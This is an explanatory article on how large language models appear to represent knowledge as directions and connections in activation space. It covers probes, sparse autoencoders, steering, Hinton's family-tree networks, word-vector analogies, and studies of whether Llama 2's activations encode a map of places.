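# How large language models represent knowledge as connected features

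## What does it mean for a model to hold knowledge as connected features?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Nobody enters facts into it by hand, yet a trained model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and can usually list the countries that border France. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, want to know what form this information takes. A common proposal is that properties such as "lies in Europe" correspond to directions in the space of numbers that the model computes, and that facts such as "France has the capital Paris" correspond to connections between those directions. Although "direction" has a precise meaning in this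 proposal, "connection" has at least three, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a starting vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table it learned in training. In Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023 and that researchers use in many interpretability experiments, each vector has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers.

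Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text. For example, in "The capital of France is", attention can bring information that earlier layers computed at "France" to the position of "is". The MLP works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies what remains by a second matrix. The intermediate results are the activities of the MLP's neurons.

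Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer *l* the vector is

x(l) = x(l−1) + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, compares it with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For "Paris" to get the highest probability, some layer must have added a vector that matches the stored vector for "Paris" to the stream at "is".

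The matrices and tables are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. The vectors the model computes as it processes a text are its activations, which differ from text to text. For example, "France" has one activation at layer 15 in a sentence about cheese and another in a sentence about football. Whatever the model retains about France between two conversations must be in the weights. Finding the latitude of Paris in an activation shows that the weights produced it for that text, but not where or how they store it.

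### Features as directions

A feature is a property that a model represents. According to the linear representation hypothesis, features are directions in activation space, so a researcher can measure the strength of a feature by projecting an activation onto its direction. As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers and "lies in Europe" has the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Projecting an activation onto d means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. If the activation for France is (2, 4), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.4. If the activation for Japan is (3, −1), the projection is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. France scores higher although Japan has the larger first number, because the feature depends on both numbers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the general requirement that the projection should rise steadily with the presence of the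 property in the text.

Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. A third feature would overlap with at least one of the others and distort the readings. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, far fewer than the people, places, words and grammatical properties that a model has to tell apart. Superposition gets round this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Two directions picked at random in a space of *n* dimensions have a cosine (the projection of one unit vector onto the other) of typical size 1/√n, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016. A feature present at strength 10 would then disturb the reading of another by about 0.16. These disturbances add up, but they are tolerable as long as few features are active at once. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in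 Language Models* (2025) includes in its statement of the hypothesis that the features greatly outnumber the dimensions and that the model typically uses a small fraction of the features in any one pass.

Researchers learn very little from finding that two features have almost perpendicular directions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular too. Lee, Canby and colleagues report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that this property of random directions weakened earlier claims about the geometry of concepts.

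Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version is false on present evidence, because two open models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version has plenty of support, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes it as a useful simplification in many contexts. But Lee and colleagues object that it hardly counts as a hypothesis, since no single failure could refute it. They propose that every claim of linearity specify a model, a layer, a definition of the feature and a dataset. For example, a claim about latitude at layer 20 of a named model, over a stated list of cities, is specific enough, unlike one about "the country feature in language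 models".

### Probes, autoencoders and interventions

To build a linear probe, a researcher first chooses a property to look for, such as latitude. The researcher collects the activations for a few thousand cities at some layer, pairs each activation x with the city's true latitude, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that w·x + b is as close as possible to that latitude. If the formula also works on cities left out of the fitting, the activations carry the information in a form that a linear formula can extract. Testing on left-out examples is essential. For example, a probe fitted to all of the world's countries could reproduce any labels, even random ones, because there are only about 200 countries and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

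Even a sound probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects, and a weak result does not show that the information is absent. Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda and colleagues probed an existing small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for distinguishing black pieces from white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The information was in the model all along, but the first probes used labels that did not match how the model represented it.

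A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum

x ≈ b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

over a large learned dictionary of directions d, with nearly all the strengths s equal to zero for any given token. Researchers then look at the texts on which a dictionary entry is active and give it a name. The best-known example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the company Anthropic released in 2024. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Templeton and colleagues tested an entry that they had labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". It was sensitive: it responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and to pictures. It was also fairly specific, reaching its strongest values only when the bridge was present, though other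 bridges and San Francisco landmarks could activate it weakly.

An SAE can therefore find features that nobody thought to look for, but it cannot test whether features are linear, because its formula assumes that they are. Its training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features, which doesn't guarantee that the dictionary matches the units the model computes with. Each feature's name is still a researcher's summary of the texts they inspected.

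Probes and SAEs observe activations, whereas in an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running and record what happens to the output. In the toy example, steering Japan towards Europe by three units means adding 3d to (3, −1), which gives (4.8, 1.4) and raises the reading from 1.0 to 4.0. Ablating the feature means subtracting its current contribution, which leaves (2.4, −1.8) and a reading of zero. If the model's answers about Japan then change in the expected way, the direction has a causal effect on them.

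When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is a lever that the system uses to produce its output. The experiment clearly shows that changing the feature can change the output. It does not by itself show that the model relies on the feature in ordinary text, because ordinary text never activates it that strongly. Smaller changes, especially ablations, are better evidence of that. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also notes that feature directions are rarely perfectly perpendicular and can drift from layer to layer, so a push along one of them usually moves others too.

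### Three senses of "connected"

If a model has a direction for France and another for Paris, calling the two connected may mean that their vectors lie close together, with a cosine well above chance. This proximity is symmetrical and has no label, so it can show that France is related to Paris, or to Spain, but not that Paris is its capital and Spain its neighbour. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that earlier work on the geometry of features described perpendicular directions and the shapes formed by mutually exclusive categories, but did not consider how the directions of related features might align.

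A stronger claim is that a single mathematical operation, such as adding a fixed offset or multiplying by a matrix, maps France to Paris, Japan to Tokyo and Kenya to Nairobi. Such a mapping has a direction and a label, so it can distinguish "has capital" from "borders". This claim also needs a test on cases left out of the fitting. Some matrix will send each country's vector to any chosen target as long as there are fewer countries than dimensions and the vectors are linearly independent, so a matrix that fits 150 known pairs may do no more than store those pairs. If it also gives the right capital for 50 countries left out of the fitting, the vectors share a structure that the matrix has captured.

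A model's weights connect features by making one activate another. An MLP neuron might respond when the residual stream contains both "France" and "someone is asking for a capital", and then add the direction for "Paris" to the stream. For a single weight matrix W, the strength of the connection from "France" to "Paris" is the projection of W·d(France) onto d(Paris), where d is a feature's direction. This is the amount of "Paris" that one unit of "France" produces.

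These three kinds of connection can occur separately. A weight matrix can map each country to its capital even if every country and capital has a random vector. The features are then wired together without being close to each other, and the matrix will fail on any country it was not built to include. Spain and Portugal can lie close together although neither activates the other. And a researcher may find a mapping that correctly takes countries to capitals, even though the model uses a different mechanism to get from France to Paris.

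### Hinton's family trees

The idea that a network could learn the features itself and connect them is about forty years old. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) starts from two rival theories of meaning, one that a concept is a set of features and the other that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Hinton wanted a network that would learn the features from the relations alone.

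Hinton used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) yield 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The network received a person and a relation and had to output the people who completed the fact. Each person had a single input unit, so the inputs made no two people more alike than any other two. Six hidden units stood between these 24 inputs and the rest of the network, so the network had to represent each person with six numbers. Hinton trained it on 100 of the facts by back-propagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights accordingly. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) introduced the method to a wide audience, and developers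 still use it.

After 1,500 passes through the training facts, Hinton inspected the six units. One separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The network had learned these properties, which helped with its task, although no training example mentioned them. None of the six units recorded a person's sex, which would be obvious to a human observer. This is probably because the relation already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), and the sex of the first person adds no useful information.

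This small system has both proximity and wiring. Most of the units ignored nationality, so each English person had almost the same vector as the Italian in the same place in the other tree, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. The weights then linked features of the first person and the relation to features of the answer. Hinton called such a link a micro-inference. In his example, a unit becomes active when the first person is old and the relation requires two people of the same age, and it then activates "old" for the answer. He later described interactions between features of this kind as understanding, a much larger claim than he needed to explain the 1986 experiment.

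Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had held back, in two runs from different starting weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers are limited evidence, but the design makes them more informative. In training, the person named in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer but had appeared with others, so a system that relied on which names occur together would have favored a wrong answer. In every test case, the network also showed a slight tendency to activate the corresponding member of the other family, an early sign of later errors.

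### Relations as matrices

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) reported that the 1986 network had trouble generalising once more than four facts were missing. Their replacement has no hidden layers. It represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, and it applies a relation to a concept by multiplying the vector by the matrix.

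Arithmetic on a clock face illustrates this. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, the operation "+3" can be a rotation by 108 degrees. The digit 4 is at 144 degrees, and rotating it by 108 gives 252 degrees, the position of 7. Paccanaro and Hinton gave their method 70 of the 90 possible facts about adding and subtracting small numbers. Without being given a layout, it learned an equivalent circle, with the digits in a different order, and got all 90 right.

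Training treats the product R·a as a noisy version of one of the known concepts, gives each concept v a probability proportional to exp(−‖R·a − v‖²), and maximises the probability of the right one. Only minimising the distance between R·a and the correct vector b would not work, because the easiest way to make all the distances small is to shrink every vector to zero. On the family trees, with three numbers per person, the method completed all 12 held-out facts. It could also name Colin's aunts, Jennifer and Margaret, when both facts identifying them were removed from training. To do this, it had to place all three people from their other relatives and learn what an aunt is from other people's aunts. *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, a 2001 follow-up by Paccanaro and Hinton, claimed better generalisation on the family task than any previously published method.

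This is a pure case of mapping, but it exists by design because the training procedure adjusted the vectors until matrices could connect them. The method's success shows that family relations can be represented this way, not whether a network trained for another purpose would do so. Researchers now study that second question in language models by fitting a matrix and an offset to activations that were not trained to have this structure.

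### Country and capital in word vectors

Static word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, gave the first well-known sign that a relation could take a simple geometric form without a model being explicitly trained to produce it. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", landed very close to "queen". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) presented skip-gram, a fast method that learns each word's vector by using it to predict nearby words. Paris − France + Italy gave Rome. The offset from France to Paris was roughly the same as the offset from Italy to Rome, so a single offset could represent "has capital".

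They measured the effect with 8,869 questions about meaning, including capitals, currencies and the states of American cities, and 10,675 about grammar. An answer counted as correct only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. The best skip-gram vectors, which had 1,000 dimensions and were trained on six billion words of news text, scored 66.1% on meaning and 65.1% on grammar. Averaging the offset over ten example pairs instead of using one improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, as one would expect if each pair's offset is a common step plus noise. One error, from a smaller set of vectors, was tapas as the French counterpart of Japan's sushi. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) then plotted 1,000-dimensional vectors, trained without any information about what a capital is, in two dimensions.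 Countries appeared on one side and their capitals on the other, with roughly parallel lines between them.

The scores depend on leaving the three words in the question out of the search for the nearest word. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that when they stay in, the offset is usually too small to reach a different word, so adding the step from France to Paris to Italy tends to give a point still nearest to one of those three words. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) compared the method with baselines that make no proper use of the offset. One of them just returns the nearest neighbour of the third word, which is sometimes the right answer, so a correct answer can reflect proximity rather than a mapping. The scores also depend on the choice of questions. GloVe, a rival set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogies but fell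 below 30% on a larger and more varied test, according to Lee and colleagues.

These are faults in the test, and *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) rightly separates them from the question of whether the offsets exist. We can check that directly by comparing the directions of Paris − France and Beijing − China. For capitals, there is reason to think the directions match, at least approximately, but a static embedding could not use this fact because it is only a table of vectors. The researcher does the subtraction and addition, and the table has no connections through which "France" could activate "Paris".

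The offsets can arise from the statistics of text alone. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) describes each word by a set of yes-or-no attributes and derives from them how often any two words occur together. If each attribute multiplies the odds of meeting a given neighbour by its own factor, the logarithms of those factors add, so switching one attribute on shifts every word's vector by the same amount, which is the offset. This also explains why the analogies survive when researchers delete from the corpus all the word pairs that stand in the relation. A country-capital offset does not depend on sentences that put Paris beside France, because it can come from how often each word occurs with the rest of the vocabulary.

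## Do activations contain a map of places, or only associations between words?

Unlike "has capital", which links each country to one city, location links every place to every other. For example, Paris is nearer to Brussels than to Madrid, and nearer to Madrid than to Lima. Latitude and longitude are enough to work out all of these distances, so researchers have looked for them in the activations for place names. Linear probes recover both quite accurately, but this result is hard to interpret because a probe can also recover coordinates from activations that only mark which country a place is in, and from static word embeddings, which record only which words occur together.

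### Rough maps from word counts

Researchers found geographic information in text before large language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), cited in Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models* (2026), recovered the relative locations of cities with latent semantic analysis, a method that compresses word counts into short vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) report in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that early studies of this kind covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

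*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) suggests how geographic information gets into text. Copenhagen and Malmö are in different countries, but a bridge connects them, so writers mention them together. Towns in one municipality appear alongside its name, and articles about a natural disaster can name places across a whole region. Thousands of such shared mentions might be enough to locate a city fairly well, even if no sentence states its position.

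They tested this on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put each name into short sentences such as "She moved to X", took activations from five language models of the time, and fitted a linear probe on 80% of the cities. They then fitted it again on shuffled coordinates and computed

error reduction = 1 − (error with true coordinates) / (error with shuffled coordinates),

which is 0 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. The best language model, the large version of BERT, scored 0.555 and GPT-2 scored 0.364. Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings, scored 0.498, and with a small nonlinear probe it beat all five models. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, roughly enough to get the continent right. The language models seemed to contain little geography, and hardly more than the word vectors did.

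Liétard and colleagues also compared the vectors directly and found that, in every model, vectors for cities in the same country were more similar than vectors for cities in different countries. But the difference in average cosine ranged from 0.27 in Word2Vec to 0.01 in GPT-2. In GPT-2, the vectors for almost all cities pointed in nearly the same direction (an average cosine of 0.89 even across countries), so similarity between its raw activations is a poor guide to what they contain.

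### Latitude and longitude in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this weak result to the models' small size. The largest model Liétard and colleagues probed had 345 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), whereas the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. Gurnee and Tegmark collected 39,585 names of places around the world, including cities, lakes, islands and buildings, and kept only those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. They ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token in every layer.

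For one layer, this gives a matrix A with a row for each place and a column for each of the activation's numbers (4,096 in the 7B model, 8,192 in the 70B model). A second matrix Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes. The probe is a matrix of weights W, chosen by ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate to fit chance patterns in the training places. Gurnee and Tegmark set the penalty strength, λ, by cross-validation within the training places and then tested the probe on places left out of training.

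They measured success with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared deviations of the true values from their mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that gives every place the average coordinates scores 0. On unseen places, R² was 0.881 for the 7B model, 0.896 for the 13B model and 0.911 for the 70B model. These scores are high, but R² compares squared errors, so an R² of 0.911 still means a typical error of √0.089, or about 30%, of the spread of the places.

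Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Pythia, an older family of open models, did much worse, probably because its training data had 300 billion tokens, compared with two trillion for Llama 2. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, which suggests that the model computes location-related features whenever it reads a familiar place name. But putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered accuracy.

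Nonlinear probes with 256 neurons raised R² only slightly, to 0.926 for the 70B model. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this strong evidence that the coordinates are linear features, or at least that a linear formula can extract them. But in *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found that nonlinear probes clearly beat linear ones in two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2. They also pointed out a flaw in using squared errors in degrees. Fiji lies near 178° east and Samoa near 172° west, so their longitudes differ numerically by 350 although the islands are only 10 degrees apart. When Chen and colleagues trained some probes to minimise distance on the surface of the globe instead, the countries separated more clearly on the resulting maps.

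The results were weaker for smaller areas. In the 70B model, R² was 0.864 for places in the United States but 0.359 for 19,838 schools, churches, bridges and other sites in New York City. In the 7B model, R² for the New York sites was only 0.219. Most of these sites are obscure, so a model may have seen too little text about them. Gurnee and Tegmark took the improvement from 7B to 70B as a promising sign that larger models might do better, but an R² of 0.359 means the probe gives at best a rough idea of where in the city a site is.

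Another test checked whether the same directions encode location for all kinds of places. A model might have one "latitude" direction for cities and a separate one for lakes, and a probe fitted to both would add them together. The test left out all places of one kind during fitting and measured the proximity error, which is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the error was 0.113 when that kind of place was in the training data and 0.147 when it was not. Different kinds of places therefore largely share the same directions, although a lake and a city in Kenya could also share an "is in Kenya" feature.

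### Country labels can produce the same map

Gurnee and Tegmark raise this problem themselves. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each country and no information about where the countries are. Take three countries with perpendicular directions, so that every French place has the activation (1, 0, 0), every Kenyan place (0, 1, 0) and every Australian place (0, 0, 1). Their latitudes are roughly 47° north, 0° and 25° south. A probe fitted to these places will arrive at weights close to

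w = (47, 0, −25).

The probe predicts 47 for any French city, 0 for any Kenyan one and −25 for any Australian one. The prediction is off by only four degrees for both Lille (51°) and Marseille (43°). On a plot, the three countries appear in the correct order from north to south. But the distance between any two of the three activations is √2, so the activations don't place Kenya between France and Australia. The order comes entirely from the latitudes that the researcher supplied. With international dialling codes as labels, the same procedure would yield w = (33, 254, 61) and predict the codes of new cities in these countries perfectly.

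Testing on unseen cities does not expose the problem, because the probe was trained on other places in the same countries. Country labels alone are enough to explain the scores. Barenholtz calculated the R² of a predictor that is given only each place's true country and returns the average coordinates of the training places there. It was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any probe on Llama 2. A probe could therefore reach an R² of 0.9 whether the model has a map or only information about which country each place is in.

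A researcher can tell a map from word associations by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data. If Australia is left out in the toy example, no training place has any strength in the third direction. The penalty then keeps the probe's weight on that direction at zero, and the probe gives Australian cities the same constant as cities in any other unseen country. If the activations contained a true latitude component, the probe could have learned it from other countries and would still put Australia in the south.

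When Gurnee and Tegmark left each country in turn out of the probe's training data, the proximity error for the 70B model rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes were much less accurate but still far better than chance. The smaller models had similar errors, 0.170 for the 7B model and 0.156 for the 13B model. Within the United States, leaving out whole states raised the 70B model's error from 0.121 to 0.188. Leaving out whole boroughs of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from guessing. In the plots, the probes tended to put an unseen country in the correct direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

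Testing a probe on a country left out of its training data is weak evidence for a map, because regional features would give a similar result. Suppose the activations also have a direction for "is in Europe" and the training places include cities in France, Spain and Sweden. Fitting the probe can give that direction a weight that suits all three countries. The probe then places a Belgian city somewhere in Europe, even if its training data included no Belgian cities. Leaving out single countries rules out a model that has only country labels, but not one that has labels at several levels, such as country and continent.

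When Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, the probes failed on every set of vectors. The activations of Llama 2 7B gave an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than giving every place the average coordinates. The median latitude error for Europe was 34 degrees, about the distance from Paris to the Sahel. The longitude test is partly unfair because most places in the Americas are farther west than anything in the remaining data, so the probe has to extrapolate, and because longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific. But the probes also failed on latitude, where the other continents cover nearly the whole range. Llama 2 7B therefore does not seem to have a single direction for "north" that a researcher could find from four continents and apply to the fifth.

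### Static vectors as a baseline

While the country-label objection concerns the probe, Barenholtz's main argument concerns the vectors given to it. If a probe gets the same results from static word embeddings as from a language model's activations, those results cannot show that the model has gone beyond associations between words. Barenholtz used the same places, training and test split, and type of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark, but replaced each activation with the average of the static vectors for the words in the place's name. A name such as "St. Peter's Basilica" was therefore never processed as a whole.

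These averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, depending on the set of word vectors. To find the source of this signal, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names changes with longitude or latitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and names of western places were closer to American universities such as Purdue and UCLA. Words associated with the south included "Mozambican" and "dengue". The correlations between these similarities and latitude or longitude reached 0.45. By combining hundreds of such associations, a probe can roughly estimate where a place is, even though none of the words is a coordinate.

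Averaging gives the same vector to places that share a name, such as the Canadian city and the Australian state called Victoria. To distinguish such places, Barenholtz added vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one static vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. The table gives the results for the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true coordinates after subtracting each country's average from both, which measures how well the probe orders places within a country.

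| Vectors | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Order within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
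| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

The article vectors match Pythia on R² and come within about 0.1 of Llama 2, but their median error is about twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama 2's. The two measures give different results because R² depends on squared errors, which a few very large misses can dominate. Pythia puts most places much closer to their true positions than the article vectors do, but it must make some bigger mistakes. Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia on coordinates, which is true only of R². Median error is at least as relevant to whether a model has a map.

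Much of Llama 2's lead still comes from sorting places into the right countries. Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removed all predicted differences between places in the same country, but R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so those differences contained more error than information. The predicted order of places within continents is more accurate, with a correlation of 0.80 for latitude against 0.33 for GloVe, but knowing only the country gives 0.92.

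In another test, Barenholtz used a linear formula to predict Llama 2's activations from the static vectors, then removed the predictable part. That part accounted for at most a third of the variation in the activations, but without it R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing an equal amount of variation in random directions had almost no effect. Most of the information the coordinate probe reads from Llama 2 is therefore also in static vectors.

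Barenholtz gives several reasons for caution and does not conclude that language models lack internal maps. The article vectors have an unfair advantage because a Wikipedia link already identifies the place, while Llama 2 has to infer it from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the list of places. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that fixed associations can be enough once the identity of a place is known, not as a fair comparison with the language model. Averaged word vectors, on the other hand, are a crude summary of word use, so they probably understate how much associations can explain. The largest model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better on unseen continents. The comparison does not include experiments that change activations.

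The comparison shows that accurate decoding is not evidence of anything beyond word associations, at least until someone reports how accurately the same places can be decoded from static vectors. But associations and maps aren't necessarily alternatives, because a map could arise from associations. Even the article vectors place most of the world in a blurred but recognisable layout.

### Geography below the level of countries

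Some of the best evidence that activations encode geography within countries comes from a control experiment in Barenholtz's paper. He removed from Llama 2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. As expected, R² dropped to 0.01 or less. But a new probe fitted to what was left ordered places within countries much better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 instead of 0.35 for latitude and 0.53 instead of 0.23 for longitude. This is probably because differences between countries account for about 96% of the variation in coordinates, so an ordinary probe uses its weights to capture them, and its errors about countries obscure the smaller differences within them.

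After Barenholtz also removed the part that static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. The activations therefore contain information about where in a country a place lies, and most of it cannot be recovered linearly from averaged word vectors. A feature for each American state would produce much of this geographic order even without a continuous map, because nearly a third of the places are in the Americas, many of them in the United States.

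In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero looked for such regions without predicting coordinates. They gave Mistral 7B about 20,000 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four American states. At each of three layers, they calculated Moran's I for each of the 4,096 numbers in the activation. Geographers use this statistic to test whether neighbouring places have similar values. It multiplies each place's deviation from the average by the deviations of its neighbours, adds up the products and divides by the overall variation. A result near zero means there is no spatial pattern, and a positive result means that neighbours tend to have similar values.

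Of the 12,288 numbers in the activation, 1,841 (15%) had a Moran's I of at least 0.3. This partly results from the experiment's design. De Sabbata and colleagues added the province, state or country to each place name, as in "Verona, New Jersey", to distinguish places with the same name, and then averaged the activations over all the tokens. Neighbouring places often shared a word, so their activations were bound to be somewhat similar. But some patterns did not follow the words in the prompts. One number rose steadily from northern to southern Italy, although no prompt mentioned north or south.

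They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer. One of its features was active across southern Italy and low elsewhere, another responded to large cities such as New York, London and Milan, and a third covered both north-eastern Italy and north-western England, for no obvious reason. Only 67 of the 32,768 features, or 0.2%, had a clear spatial pattern. But over 99.5% of the features were never active on any of the place names, so those 67 were more than two fifths of the about 154 in use. Having so many unused features is a sign of a poor decomposition, and De Sabbata and colleagues call their results preliminary.

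A feature for southern Italy fits Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that models represent location as a mesh of reference points at several scales. The model would represent a place as a combination of the nearest points at each scale, from the continent down to the neighbourhood. If that is right, labels and a map differ only in degree. Adding "in the south", "near Naples" and "on the coast" to "in Italy" narrows down the position, and with enough overlapping regions the labels locate a place almost as well as coordinates do.

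### How distance gets into word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how word associations could produce a map. Their starting point is a table M with a row and a column for each word. The entry for words i and j is approximately

log(P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))),

where P(i, j) is the probability that the two words occur near each other and P(i) and P(j) are their overall frequencies. The entry is positive if they meet more often than chance would predict. Methods such as Word2Vec learn vectors whose products approximate this table. More precisely, they learn its leading eigenvectors, which are patterns of numbers over the words that stay the same, apart from a scale factor, when multiplied by M. The scale factor is the eigenvalue, and each pattern enters the word vectors multiplied by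 the square root of its eigenvalue.

The central assumption is that for a set of places, the entries of M depend only on the distance between them. Imagine three towns, A, B and C, at equal intervals along a road. Let the entry be 1 for a town with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for the two towns at the ends:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

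After subtracting what the three towns have in common, two patterns remain. The stronger one is (1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 0.8, and the weaker is (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalue 0.4. Scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square roots of the eigenvalues, they give the towns the coordinates

A = (0.63, 0.26), B = (0, −0.52), C = (−0.63, 0.26).

The first coordinate is position along the road. The second bends the line into a curve. The method uses no data on where the towns are, and the order comes only from how often their names occur together. In the earlier example of three countries with perpendicular directions, all the off-diagonal entries are equal, so they don't put the countries in any order. Word statistics therefore yield a map if co-occurrence falls gradually with distance, but only a set of labels if it just drops at the border.

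With more places, the patterns become waves. The strongest vary slowly across the whole region, and weaker ones vary faster. A linear probe recovers position by adding up waves in the right proportions. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced places in a D-dimensional space that wraps around, the squared error of the best probe on the r strongest components shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D). Halving this bound takes twice as many components for a timeline (D = 1) and four times as many for a map (D = 2). A combination of waves that reproduces latitude over the training places may not give the correct latitude elsewhere, which may be one reason probes fail on unseen continents.

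Real places are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the patterns numerically for the 48 contiguous American states, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the centres of two states. They compared the predicted patterns with those in word embeddings, in text-embedding models (which turn a whole text into one vector) and inside a large language model. In all three, the leading patterns changed slowly across the map, much as predicted. The match is qualitative, but the method avoids the country-label problem because all 48 states are in the same country. It also uses no probe, so a researcher could not supply the coordinates through one. Perpendicular labels for the states would not produce a smooth gradient across the country.

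Like the country-capital offset, such a layout does not depend on sentences that mention two of the places together. Karkada and colleagues demonstrated this with the months, which form a circle in word embeddings. The circle survived when they deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the table, because hundreds of other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are also seasonal, and how often each month appears with them is enough to place it on the circle. They expect the same of geography, where words for local foods, languages, institutions and weather could determine where each place sits. Their proofs cover only word embeddings, not the way large language models adjust their activations to context.

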